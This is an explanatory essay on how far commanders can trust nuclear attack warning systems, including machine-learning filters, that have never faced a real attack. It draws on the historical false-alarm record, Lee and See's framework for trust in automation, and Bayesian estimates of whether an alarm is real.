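# Calibrating Trust in Machine Attack Warnings That Have Never Faced a Real Attack

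## What is a machine warning assessment, and what would calibrated trust in it mean?

A nuclear attack warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and duty crews that a state runs around the clock to alert its leaders to incoming missiles before they land. The United States and Russia built theirs during the Cold War and still operate them. A warning assessment is the judgment this network produces about whether sensor data or other intelligence show an attack. Machines make part of that judgment and people make the rest. A commander and then a head of government have to decide how far to believe it. No such network has ever faced a nuclear attack, so they lack the experience on which people normally base such a belief.

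Most public information concerns the American system. One detailed source is a missile warning instruction that US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, issued in 2011 and released in redacted form in 2018. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, cautions that newer procedures may have replaced parts of it. The instruction divides warning into three tasks. Detection means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out whether the event threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means getting the result to the command centers.

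### From the satellite to the president

The first sign of a launch is usually heat. Infrared satellites, chiefly those of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), detect the exhaust plume of a rising rocket and send the data to a ground station at Buckley in Colorado. Software there joins successive detections into a track, the apparent path of one object. The system automatically raises an alert when a heat signature is large enough or a path looks ballistic (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*). According to Hayes, crews at Buckley see between six and 20 real missiles on an uneventful shift, most of them presumably tests, space launches and weapons fired in regional wars.

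Ground radars come next, once the missile has climbed above their horizon. Early-warning radars stand in Alaska, Greenland, Britain, Massachusetts and California, among other places. *Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985) describes the warning chain during the Cold War, and its basic shape has not changed since. Radars detect the missile minutes after the satellites do and predict where it will land. At one family of radars, the operator also passed on how confident he or she was in the report, so a person's judgment of the warning entered the chain quite early.

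The data then go to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command in Colorado. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes the checks. Analysts weigh the data against the international situation, confirmation must come from two kinds of sensor, and an emergency conference links the command centers to pool their information. If North America appears to be under attack, NORAD's commander is responsible for giving the president and the Canadian prime minister an official assessment (DeGering, 2016, *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?*). The assessment is a grade that states how confident the commander is that the attack is real. One grade in the 2011 instruction is "YES", and officers must assess each nuclear explosion afresh even if they have already graded earlier events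 "YES". This grade has no number attached, so the president cannot compare it with a frequency from past cases.

All of this has to happen while the missiles are in flight. A Russian land-based missile would take about thirty minutes to reach its target in the United States, according to Lewis in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* If the president wants the option of firing American land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them, the launch must also happen within that half hour. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, puts the launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. That leaves at most 28 minutes for warning and decision together with land-based missiles, or 18 with submarine missiles.

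Lewis estimates that the president would get two or three of those minutes at best. For a land-based launch, that leaves about twenty-five minutes for satellite detection, radar confirmation, NORAD's assessment, the conference and the briefing on options. Individual steps can be quick. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, establishing that the attack data were false took one to three minutes.

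Chambers and colleagues argue that a president can always decline to fire and keep gathering information, and that officials would move back and forth between assessing the situation and drawing up options rather than follow a fixed sequence. They think only a massive strike that looked likely to destroy American forces on the ground would create strong pressure to fire within minutes, and that an all-out American launch against a threat that did not exist is extremely unlikely. They may well be right, but this is a judgment about how leaders would behave, and it does not lengthen the half hour. If such a strike appeared to be under way, the president would still have only minutes to decide whether to believe a grade that arrived over a voice or video link.

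### Where machine learning comes in

Very little of this chain has been shown to use machine learning, meaning software that derives its rules from examples rather than applying limits set by an engineer, as older software does. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) described the American systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming information.

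The best-documented case is at the satellite stage, where the defense company Northrop Grumman developed a program called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. It addresses a problem with more sensitive sensors, which also pick up more things that are not missiles. In January 2024 C4ISRNET, a defense news outlet, reported that Space Force personnel were tracking thousands of potential missile incidents a month. Northrop trained the software on real-world data. The software compares an object's speed, shape and altitude with profiles of known missiles, flags what does not fit, and leaves the decision to the operator. When a country fields a new weapon, Northrop has to add it to the training data.

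Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* (2024), gives two numbers: some 1,200 false alarms for each real launch, and a cut of 80% in false tracks from the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit. Taken together, they leave about 240 false tracks per launch. A track that survives the filter would then be a real missile about once in 241 times, where before it was once in 1,201. That saves a great deal of attention, but nobody should mistake it for a believable alarm, and the later steps exist to throw out the rest. (The ratio cannot be counting the same thing as C4ISRNET's monthly incidents. At six launches a shift it would mean more than 7,000 false tracks before the crew went home, so presumably most of them never reach a person.)

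Besides the 80% figure, a buyer would want to know how many real missiles the software marks as false, since a program could remove every false track by throwing away every track. John Stengel, the Northrop director responsible, told C4ISRNET that no real missile should be marked as false, but that is a design goal, not a measurement. Northrop planned to deliver the software in early 2025, and Reim reported that operational use would begin that year. Both reports were published before then, and Agahi, writing nearly two years after the planned delivery, still describes what the software could do "if successful". The software is therefore a working product scheduled for use in missile warning, but these sources don't document that it is part of the warning chain.

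DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is further from use, since it is still a request to companies, with a deadline of September 24, 2026. DIU, the Defense Innovation Unit, is the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology. It wants software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats, and that displays new data within five seconds, preferably two. The request does not mention nuclear warning. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes it as a missile-defense project, in which the operator must decide how to use scarce interceptors.

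DIU's request shows what a military buyer thinks an officer needs in order to believe such a machine. DIU asks for "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance". Data provenance is a trail from each conclusion back to the data behind it, and a confidence score is the probability or grade that a system attaches to its own assessment. DIU does not require that the scores match how often the alerts turn out to be right, although it favors bidders who can validate their models on realistic test cases. It also expects the same scored alerts to serve an analyst who works through each one, a person who only supervises, and a fully automated workflow.

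Beyond these two cases, the public material mostly consists of stated intentions and inferences. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to fuse sensor data to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster, but they acknowledge that they are assuming this from official hints because so much is classified. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, reproduces the 2025 testimony of Strategic Command's commander, who promised that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that a human would be "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or executing a president's decision on nuclear use. Chambers and colleagues report that a decision-support system for the president, software that provides assessments or recommendations but does not itself act, was already in development in 2019. They compare it to the hurricane models that help presidents in other emergencies and do not describe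 it as AI.

### Hits, false alarms and reliance

A human in the loop is a safeguard only if the person has some grounds for agreeing or disagreeing with the machine. Those grounds start with three quantities. The hit rate is the share of real attacks that would raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is how many times per week or year an alarm goes off when there is no attack. The base rate is how often attacks occur, or how likely one is before anyone considers the alarm.

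Operators can lower the warning threshold to catch more attacks, but this produces more false alarms. The 2011 instruction, as Hayes quotes it, describes the relationship between performing a warning task and making anomalous reports as "adjustable" and adds that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". The United States makes this trade-off differently for two kinds of attack, using the same satellites. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, commanders chose what they call "assured" warning, accepting more false reports in exchange for speed, since a unit loses little by sheltering unnecessarily. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires information that is timely, accurate and "unambiguous". Hayes thinks a design that relies on unambiguous information is often misleading, "if not delusional", because information in a crisis is degraded.

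The setting can also change with the situation. In peacetime, operators who warn of short-range missiles must take two actions to release a report, to guard against mistakes. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce that to one. A false-alarm rate measured in peacetime may therefore not hold in a crisis, when people most want to use it.

NORAD's human analysts supply the base rate when they consider the international situation, because they are in effect judging how likely an attack was before the sensors reported anything. The same signal from the same equipment deserves more belief during a war between nuclear powers than on an ordinary night.

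Trust is a person's expectation that the system will be right, while reliance is acting on its output, including the absence of a warning. A president who goes to bed on a quiet evening is relying on the absence of a warning to mean that no attack is coming. Nearly all reliance on attack warning has been of this kind, though hardly anyone notices it.

### Lee and See on calibrated trust

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on automation in cockpits, factories and ships. Lee and See reviewed that research, together with work on trust between people, in *Trust in automation* (2004), and most later discussion uses some version of their terms. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behavior if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behavior. An operator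 can therefore trust an automatic system without relying on it, for instance when there is no time to engage it.

In their account, trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities and leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Distrust falls short of the machine's capabilities and leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers. More trust is therefore not better in itself. An officer who has little trust in a warning system that is often wrong is well calibrated.

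Lee and See add two refinements that matter for a long chain of sensors and judgments. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who trusts a superb system and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. An officer might have excellent reason to trust SBIRS to detect a rocket, having watched it do so every day, and far less reason to trust the judgment that this rocket is the start of a nuclear attack. Without specificity, confidence from the daily task carries over to the one nobody has ever observed.

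Lee and See name three bases for trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past, including its reliability, its predictability, and its ability to achieve the operator's goals. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. If Strategic Command were to use an engine built for missile defense for nuclear warning, the purpose basis would weaken even though the code had not changed.

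The bases also support one another, because a person who understands the process can estimate performance from it, and a person who has watched performance long enough can guess at the process. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several bases, but is fragile when it rests on only one.

Calibrated trust is a property of a person and is easily confused with a calibrated confidence score, which is a property of a machine. A machine's scores are calibrated when they match how often it is right, so that assessments scored 90% are right nine times in ten. Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. An officer may disbelieve a machine whose scores are accurate. Another may have calibrated trust in a badly calibrated machine, because they know from long use that its "90%" comes true about half the time and discount it accordingly. Checking either kind directly requires a record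 of past cases in which the system's output can be compared with what really happened.

For attack warning, that comparison has four possible outcomes. When no attack is under way, the system can raise an alarm, which has happened, or stay silent, which happens every day. These cases accumulate and provide evidence about the false-alarm rate. During an attack, the system can raise an alarm or stay silent. Only these two outcomes could reveal the hit rate directly, and neither has ever occurred. Exercises supply simulated attacks, but their results form a separate record, and it is uncertain how far they carry over to a real attack. Half of the performance basis of trust is therefore missing. An officer with thirty years on the watch floor can know very well how often the system raises false alarms, but have no observed case of how it responds to a real attack.

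## What has the record of attack warning tested so far?

An officer who reports a nuclear attack is making five claims: something was launched, it is a missile of a particular type, it is heading here, it is one of many, and someone means it as a nuclear attack. Each claim has its own record. Daily rocket launches test the first, the next three have been partly tested, and the last has never been tested.

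### Launch, type and direction

The Defense Support Program (DSP), the satellite system that preceded SBIRS, has the longest satellite record. According to Albon (2026) in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, the United States launched the first DSP satellite in 1970 and the last of 23 in 2007. The satellites watched for Soviet missiles during the Cold War and detected the ones Iraq fired in 1991. They also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions.

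A warning satellite recognizes a missile by its resemblance to earlier ones. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a Senate inquiry, explains that the system compared each heat signature with signatures already observed from Soviet missiles. Crews can discover that a supposed launch was a fire. They can also discover a launch they missed if the rocket reached orbit, because it leaves a new object there and the military catalogs objects in orbit. Someone could therefore calculate a hit rate, at least for space launches, but any such figure is probably classified.

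A warning's claim about missile type depends on a library of signatures from past launches, which grows with every flight test another country carries out. A missile that has flown many times should be easy to recognize, but a rocket that is unfamiliar or appears in an unexpected place is harder to identify. In January 1995 Russian crews correctly detected a launch but mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible Trident, a missile that American submarines carry. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, rate the incident as roughly equal to the highest level of American alarm, at which leaders decide whether to fire back.

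NORAD must also judge whether each foreign launch threatens North America, which Air & Space Forces Magazine described as routine work in 1985. The right answer has always been no, because nobody has yet fired a ballistic missile at North America, but crews have not always reached it immediately. On March 15, 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during troop training. Launches there were not unusual, but *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a White House memo (Odom, 1980), reports that the "fan" of one track, the range of places where the missile might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Crews have never had the chance to correctly identify a missile attack on North America, though they have had many chances to identify attacks in the Middle East.

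### What the missile wars added

Most of the recent cases have been Iranian launches. In January 2020, Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at American troops at Al Asad Air Base in Iraq. On April 13, 2024, it launched about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones toward Israel, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*. On October 1, 2024, it fired about 200 more missiles, nearly all ballistic. American crews tracked Iranian launches again in the 2026 war.

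*First Warning* describes how a crew works under that load. An alert tone sounds for each new track. An operator checks the trajectory and the missile's developing profile, and a second experienced operator confirms it. About half a dozen people work on each track. They pass the result to an operations center in California, which identifies the bases and ships in danger. The unit responsible, Mission Delta 4, also provides warning of attacks on the United States, so its people have now practiced detection, identification and impact prediction on weapons fired in real attacks.

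Almost all the public evidence on how well the crews did comes from the people who did the work. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Even Better'*, crew members say that October went better than April, with "a lot better warning times" and more accurate data. They credit new training scenarios, shorter scripts and updated software. *Seconds Matter*, a Space Force article (Ayre, 2026), reports that one crew tracked nearly 200 missiles in October and cut processing timelines by more than 38 percent. It also credits the crew with a 74 percent reduction across 150 missile defense engagements, but does not explain what was reduced. In April 2026 the head of US Space Command said that American space systems were proving effective at detecting Iranian launches quickly (Combs, 2026, *No one can hear you screen*).

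None of these accounts gives the number of missiles the satellites missed or the number of false reports. The military could probably work out both by comparing the warnings with an independent list of what Iran fired, compiled from wreckage, impact sites and other countries' radars. But the April data may have gaps. A major at the California center told the magazine that his unit later removed bottlenecks "so that we could have far more events recorded".

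The barrages are also the main real test of the claim that a missile is one of many, because launches before 2020 usually came singly. The largest barrage these accounts describe had about 200 ballistic missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome* (2025) points out that China or Russia could fire far more. A simulated Soviet attack that reached NORAD's screens by mistake in 1979 contained 1,400, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

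Operators in April 2024 also knew that something was coming, because Iran had promised to retaliate for an Israeli airstrike, so the barrage did not test how they would handle a surprise attack. Missiles flying from Iran to Israel do not cross the approaches that NORAD's early-warning radars cover, so the wars have tested the satellites much more than the radars that would have to confirm an attack on North America.

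### Counting the false alarms

The American system sorts its alarms by the kind of conference call that officers convene, and Hart and Goldwater describe three kinds. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the main command posts look at ambiguous data together. If NORAD's commander thinks a threat is possible, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference brings in the president. Hart and Goldwater's counts of these conferences for 1979 and the first half of 1980 are the closest thing to an official false-alarm rate.

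| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 (or 3, see below) |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Each routine conference followed a real physical event that a sensor had detected or a change in the sensors themselves, so most were not errors. The possible threats are more informative. They occurred about one and a half times a week in 1979 and nearly three times a week in early 1980, and roughly one threat assessment conference was held for every 37 possible threats.

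The rate also varied from year to year. Barrett and colleagues report 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year for 1977 to 1983, evidently counting only the possible threats. An officer who based expectations on the quietest year would have been wrong by a factor of almost six in the busiest. Barrett and colleagues also report either zero or two threat assessment conferences for each of those years.

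Sources differ even on that small number. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences for 1979 and 1980. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, lists a fifth, on June 6, 1980. Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Carter, *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), mentions only a missile display conference that day.

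The causes of false alarms are better documented than their total number, and they vary widely. The best-known Soviet case is the alarm of September 26, 1983, when the Oko satellite system reported five American missiles with the "highest" confidence, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019).

| Date | What the system reported | Cause | First claim that was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | A submarine missile off Oregon | A radar picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit | Something was launched |
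| November 9, 1979 | A mass attack | Simulated attack data entered the live computers | Something was launched |
| March 15, 1980 | A missile that might hit North America | A real Soviet training launch with an unusual track | It is heading here |
| June 3 and 6, 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles, up to 2,020 on June 3 | A faulty chip altered outgoing messages | Something was launched |
| September 26, 1983 (Soviet) | Five American land-based missiles | Satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for launches | Something was launched |
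| January 25, 1995 (Russian) | A possible Trident missile | A Norwegian scientific rocket | It is a missile of this type |

In November 1979 and June 1980 the satellites and radars were working correctly, and the false attacks came from computers further along the warning chain. The June 1980 fault was in a chip. NORAD continuously sent its command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go, and the faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. On June 3 Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, saw two missiles on its screen, then 200, then 2,020. The Pentagon's screen at one point showed 220 missiles that had supposedly landed. NORAD's own screens, which received the data by another route, showed no missiles.

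Bomber crews had already started their engines as a precaution when officers concluded, within minutes, that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons for that conclusion: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things.

The data of November 1979 offered fewer clues. They simulated an all-out Soviet attack, and Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that operators could not mistake the pattern for anything else. The same information also appeared at several command posts, so the main sign of an error was that the sensors had detected no attack. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". This is hard to reconcile with Air & Space Forces Magazine,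 which says the false data were recognized in one to three minutes. It is also hard to reconcile with the Senate report, since such a conclusion should have led to a missile attack conference and none had ever been held.

Investigators also had trouble proving the causes. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the 1979 false alarm came from software that was testing NORAD's computers, not from someone loading the wrong training tape, as newspapers reported that year, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The 1980 fault recurred on June 6, when NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to look for it, but Brown told Carter that the suspect chip would not fail again under test.

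Little information about later false alarms is public. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) states that NORAD's computer problems had continued to produce false events after the repairs, but the published summary gives no number. In 2013, Barrett and colleagues still had to use the conference counts from 1977 to 1983.

### The claim that nothing has tested

Whether a launch is a nuclear attack depends on the warhead and on the intent of the people who fired it. DSP satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, which does not reveal what the missile is carrying. They could also detect nuclear explosions, but that settles the matter only after the first warhead has gone off. Until then, officers have to judge from context whether the launch is a nuclear attack.

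Barrett and colleagues quote an account by Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, of how NORAD assessed signs of attack. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a severe crisis, intelligence would already point toward an attack, so a single false signal from one kind of sensor could be enough to produce that assessment. Blair adds that NORAD worried enough about sabotage to treat an unexplained sensor outage in a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack.

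In 1979 and 1980, officers dismissed false alarms caused by computer errors because the sensors had detected no missiles. If Blair's account is right, that safeguard would be weaker in a crisis. None of those alarms occurred during a nuclear confrontation, so none tested the rule Blair describes. False warnings did occur during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but the United States had not yet deployed DSP satellites or linked its warning systems through NORAD's computers.

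The Soviet alarm of 1983 is a closer match because it came at a time of extremely high tension, according to a Chatham House case study. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, still judged it false. But this is a single case from another country's system, and NORAD's procedures may have changed since the Cold War.

### When the equipment changes

Officers cannot assume that a new system will produce false alarms at the same rate as the one it replaces. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an advocacy group, argues that false alarms are more likely with any new system. Its examples are a rising moon that looked like a missile attack when long-range radar was new, and a gas pipeline fire that operators mistook for laser jamming when infrared satellite sensors were new. The best-known alarms fit this pattern. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* notes that Oko was newly in service in 1983. The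 NORAD computers that failed in 1979 and 1980 had come on line only in 1979, and GAO still considered them unfinished in 1981. These are examples rather than a comparison of rates, but a plausible explanation is that a new system encounters some confusing events for the first time while it is already on duty.

Repairs also affect how well past false alarms predict future ones. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, NORAD opened a separate $16 million test facility so that engineers no longer tested software on the live system. It also stopped using blank attack reports as test messages and installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts. GAO thought these measures should prevent both kinds of computer error from recurring. It was less hopeful about sensors misreading real objects, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". A count that includes the 1979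 and 1980 errors therefore overstates the risk of computer error in the repaired system, but may be about right for the risk of sensor misreadings.

The United States is now changing much of the equipment again. On September 23, 2025, a warning squadron at Buckley accepted new software for processing satellite data, part of a ground system called FORGE, according to the US Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery*. The Space Force retired the last two DSP satellites in September 2026 as it prepared to field a new warning architecture. Machine learning would add more frequent changes. Each time Northrop Grumman retrains its false-track filter, the program changes slightly, and the filter's earlier results may no longer hold exactly.

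How much of the record is lost depends on the claim being tested. Rocket plumes have not changed, and Hayes reports six missiles in a quiet shift. Assuming two shifts a day, new processing software would process data on about 360 real missiles in its first month, so crews could soon see whether it detects and identifies them properly. Serious false alarms are much rarer, with two threat assessment conferences in a bad year and none in a good one. A new system could take a decade to accumulate ten, and engineers might well have replaced parts of it by then.

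### Two machines that forecast attacks

Some systems try to forecast an attack before it is launched. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, ran one in the early 1980s as part of an operation called RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Much of what is public about it comes from a secret American review of the Soviet war scare of 1983. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), the review concluded that Soviet leaders really believed the United States might be seeking the superiority needed for a first strike.

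The same review describes the KGB's computer model, which combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data into one number, Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB's experts believed that the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike at 60 percent or above and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the model's figure was 45 percent.

The model may have measured relative power reasonably well, but the step from relative power to the likelihood of an attack was weak. The United States had never launched a nuclear first strike on the Soviet Union at any level of relative power, so the KGB had no case with which to check whether 40 percent was the danger line, or whether such a line existed at all. The years that followed did not settle the question. The absence of an attack could be explained by the figure having stayed above 40, as the model implied,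 or by an attack never having been likely.

Insurgents in Afghanistan repeatedly attacked district and provincial centers, and American forces used an AI system called Raven Sentry to forecast those attacks. Thomas Spahr, an Army colonel, described it in the journal *Parameters* in 2024. Intelligence officers began developing the system in 2019. It drew on unclassified material such as weather data, news and social media reports, commercial satellite images and records of past attacks. By October 2020, according to Spahr, it was about 70 percent accurate, comparable to human analysts, and much faster. The project ended with the American withdrawal in August 2021.

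Seventy percent accuracy is modest, and the figure does not separate missed attacks from false warnings. But Raven Sentry's users could count both. When the system warned of an attack on a town, they soon learned whether one came, and when insurgents attacked a town it had not flagged, they knew it had missed the attack. They could also keep checking as the insurgents changed their tactics. The KGB's analysts could have run their model for decades without getting any such feedback.

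## How much can be inferred from a record that contains no attack?

An officer who knows roughly how often a warning system raises false alarms, but has never seen it face an attack, can still estimate how likely an alarm is to be real. The estimate needs three numbers, two of them guesses, but it is still useful because one of the guesses affects the result much less than one might expect.

Call the hit rate h, the number of attacks per year a, and the number of false alarms per year f. Over T years there would be aT attacks, and the system would raise an alarm for haT of them. In the same period it would raise fT false alarms. Divide the real alarms by all the alarms, and T drops out:

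chance that an alarm is real = ha / (ha + f)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, with yearly rates in place of probabilities. This simple form treats all alarms as equally convincing.

### An alarm on an ordinary night

Suppose, for illustration, that attacks occur once a century on average, so a is 0.01, and that the system raises one serious false alarm a year. The false alarm rate is in line with the zero or two threat assessment conferences a year of the late Cold War. The attack rate is close to an estimate in Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013), which put the chance of nuclear war over the previous 66 years at more than 50 percent, or about 1 percent a year. That estimate also covers conventional wars that escalate, so it is probably too high for a surprise missile attack on one particular country.

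If the system would catch 99 percent of attacks, the chance that an alarm is real is 0.0099 / 1.0099, or 0.98 percent. If it would catch only half of them, the chance is 0.50 percent. An officer would presumably treat an alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100 much like one that is wrong 199 times in 200. Because the hit rate can't exceed 1, an officer who assumes a perfect system can only overestimate the chance that an alarm is real, and not by much unless the system catches very few attacks. By contrast, the attack rate and the false-alarm rate could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

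Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, studied the same problem in software that watches computers for break-ins. When break-ins are rare, how believable an alarm is depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. Axelsson imagined a site with a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intruders. Software that flagged all 20, along with one in every 100,000 innocent entries, would be right in two thirds of its alarms. If it caught only 70 percent of the intruders' entries, it would still be right 58 percent of the time. But if it caught all 20 and flagged one in every 1,000 innocent entries, it would be right only 2 percent of the time.

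### What silence is worth

The hit rate matters far more when the system is silent than when it sounds an alarm. With the same numbers, a system that catches 99 percent of attacks would miss one every 10,000 years, and a system that catches half would miss one every 200 years. That is a fiftyfold difference, compared with a twofold difference for alarms.

If attacks come once a century, the chance that one begins in any given half hour is about one in 1.75 million. An officer who concludes on an ordinary night that no attack is under way will therefore almost certainly be right, even if the warning system is broken. Axelsson found the same for intrusion detection. When the detector raised no alarm, there was nearly always no intrusion, whatever its detection rate.

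The hit rate matters much more to a leader who has some other reason to expect an attack. Suppose an intelligence source reports that missiles have just been launched, analysts give the report an even chance of being true, and the screens are empty. With a hit rate of 99 percent, the empty screens lower the chance of an attack from 50 percent to about 1 percent. With a hit rate of 50 percent, they lower it only to 33 percent.

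Quiet days provide no help with this, since a system with its power cable unplugged would stay silent on them too.

### How long a clean record would have to be

For an alarm to be as likely real as false, f has to equal ha. In the example that means about one false alarm a century. (Fifty percent is an arbitrary target, and surely too low for a decision to fire nuclear weapons.)

Showing that false alarms are very rare takes a very long time. If they occur independently at a steady rate of f per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−fT), which falls to 5 percent when fT is about 3. After T years without a false alarm, an observer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/T per year. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below one per century would take about 300 years without a false alarm, or about 474 years if there were one.

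Even a record without false alarms since the first DSP satellite in 1970 would cover less than a fifth of the time needed. A more realistic ten years without one would rule out only false-alarm rates above 0.3 a year, and at that rate an alarm would have a 3 percent chance of being real. Engineers often shorten such tests by running many copies of a machine at once. That would help less here than it seems, because 300 copies watching the same sky for a year would all encounter the same sunlit clouds and unfamiliar rockets.

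### The same alarm in a crisis

Now suppose that two nuclear powers are in a confrontation and the chance of an attack is 1 percent a week. One false alarm a year is about 0.019 a week. With a hit rate of 99 percent, the chance that an alarm is real becomes 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.019), or 34 percent. On the ordinary night, the chance was under 1 percent for the same alarm from the same equipment.

That calculation borrows the false-alarm rate from peacetime. If the crisis also triples the rate of false alarms, the chance falls to 15 percent.

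| Situation | False alarms | Chance alarm is real, hit rate 99% | Chance alarm is real, hit rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times, 1% chance of attack a year | 1 a year | 0.98% | 0.50% |
| Ordinary times, 1% chance of attack a year | 1 a century | 50% | 33% |
| Crisis, 1% chance of attack a week | 1 a year | 34% | 21% |
| Crisis, 1% chance of attack a week | 3 a year | 15% | 8% |
| Crisis, 1% chance of attack a week | 10 a year | 5% | 2.5% |

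For someone weighing an alarm in a crisis, a tripled false-alarm rate is a bigger problem than a system that would miss half of all attacks. Nobody has tested the system's false-alarm rate in a modern nuclear crisis, and that may matter more than the lack of a test in a real attack, which gets most of the attention. The chance of attack is just as uncertain. If it were 0.1 percent a week, the 34 percent probability that an alarm is real would drop to 5 percent.

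False alarms would probably be more frequent in a crisis, even if the sensors behaved exactly as before. Barrett and colleagues assume in their model that both the United States and Russia would then act on warnings from satellites or radars alone, much as Blair described for NORAD. Relying on one type of sensor gives leaders more time but removes a check that stops many false alarms. If officers in a crisis referred one in ten possible threats to a threat assessment conference, instead of one in 37 as in 1979 and early 1980, serious alarms would be almost four times as frequent.

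There is very little experience to draw on. The main case of American forces on heightened alert against the Soviet Union is the Cuban missile crisis, when they spent 30 days at raised levels, according to Barrett and colleagues. By the rule of three, even 30 crisis days with no false alarm would exclude only rates above about 36 a year. Barrett and colleagues also had little data for estimating how likely leaders are to fire in response to a mistaken alarm at the highest level. They had one case from a calm period, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when Russia did not fire, and none from a crisis, so they allowed the crisis probability to be anything from 0 to 1.

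Not knowing the false-alarm rate also lowers the chance that an alarm is real. Suppose an officer thinks the rate in a crisis is equally likely to be one a year or ten a year. The table gives a 34 percent chance that an alarm is real at the first rate and 5 percent at the second. The officer's overall chance is about 9 percent, well below the average of about 19 percent, because an alarm is much more likely to occur if the rate is high, and so is itself evidence of the higher rate. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on the American warning system, raises this kind of uncertainty as a separate problem, because the probabilities may rest on so little evidence that they are "fuzzy".

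If NORAD already counts intelligence about the crisis toward a high-confidence grade, a president who trusts the grade more because of the crisis is counting the same evidence twice.

### Scharre's argument

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons, made a related argument in a public debate in January 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. His opponent was Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer. Both wanted a human to make any decision to launch, but they disagreed about whether AI should analyze the incoming data.

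Mineiro argued that a machine that can classify an object and work out its flight path faster gives the president more time to think. Scharre replied that there is no training data for nuclear war and that AI systems fail in situations outside their training data. In Breaking Defense's paraphrase, he saw an "especially insidious" possibility that an AI warning system might predict so accurately in peacetime that people stop thinking for themselves, and might then go wrong in a crisis unlike any it had encountered.

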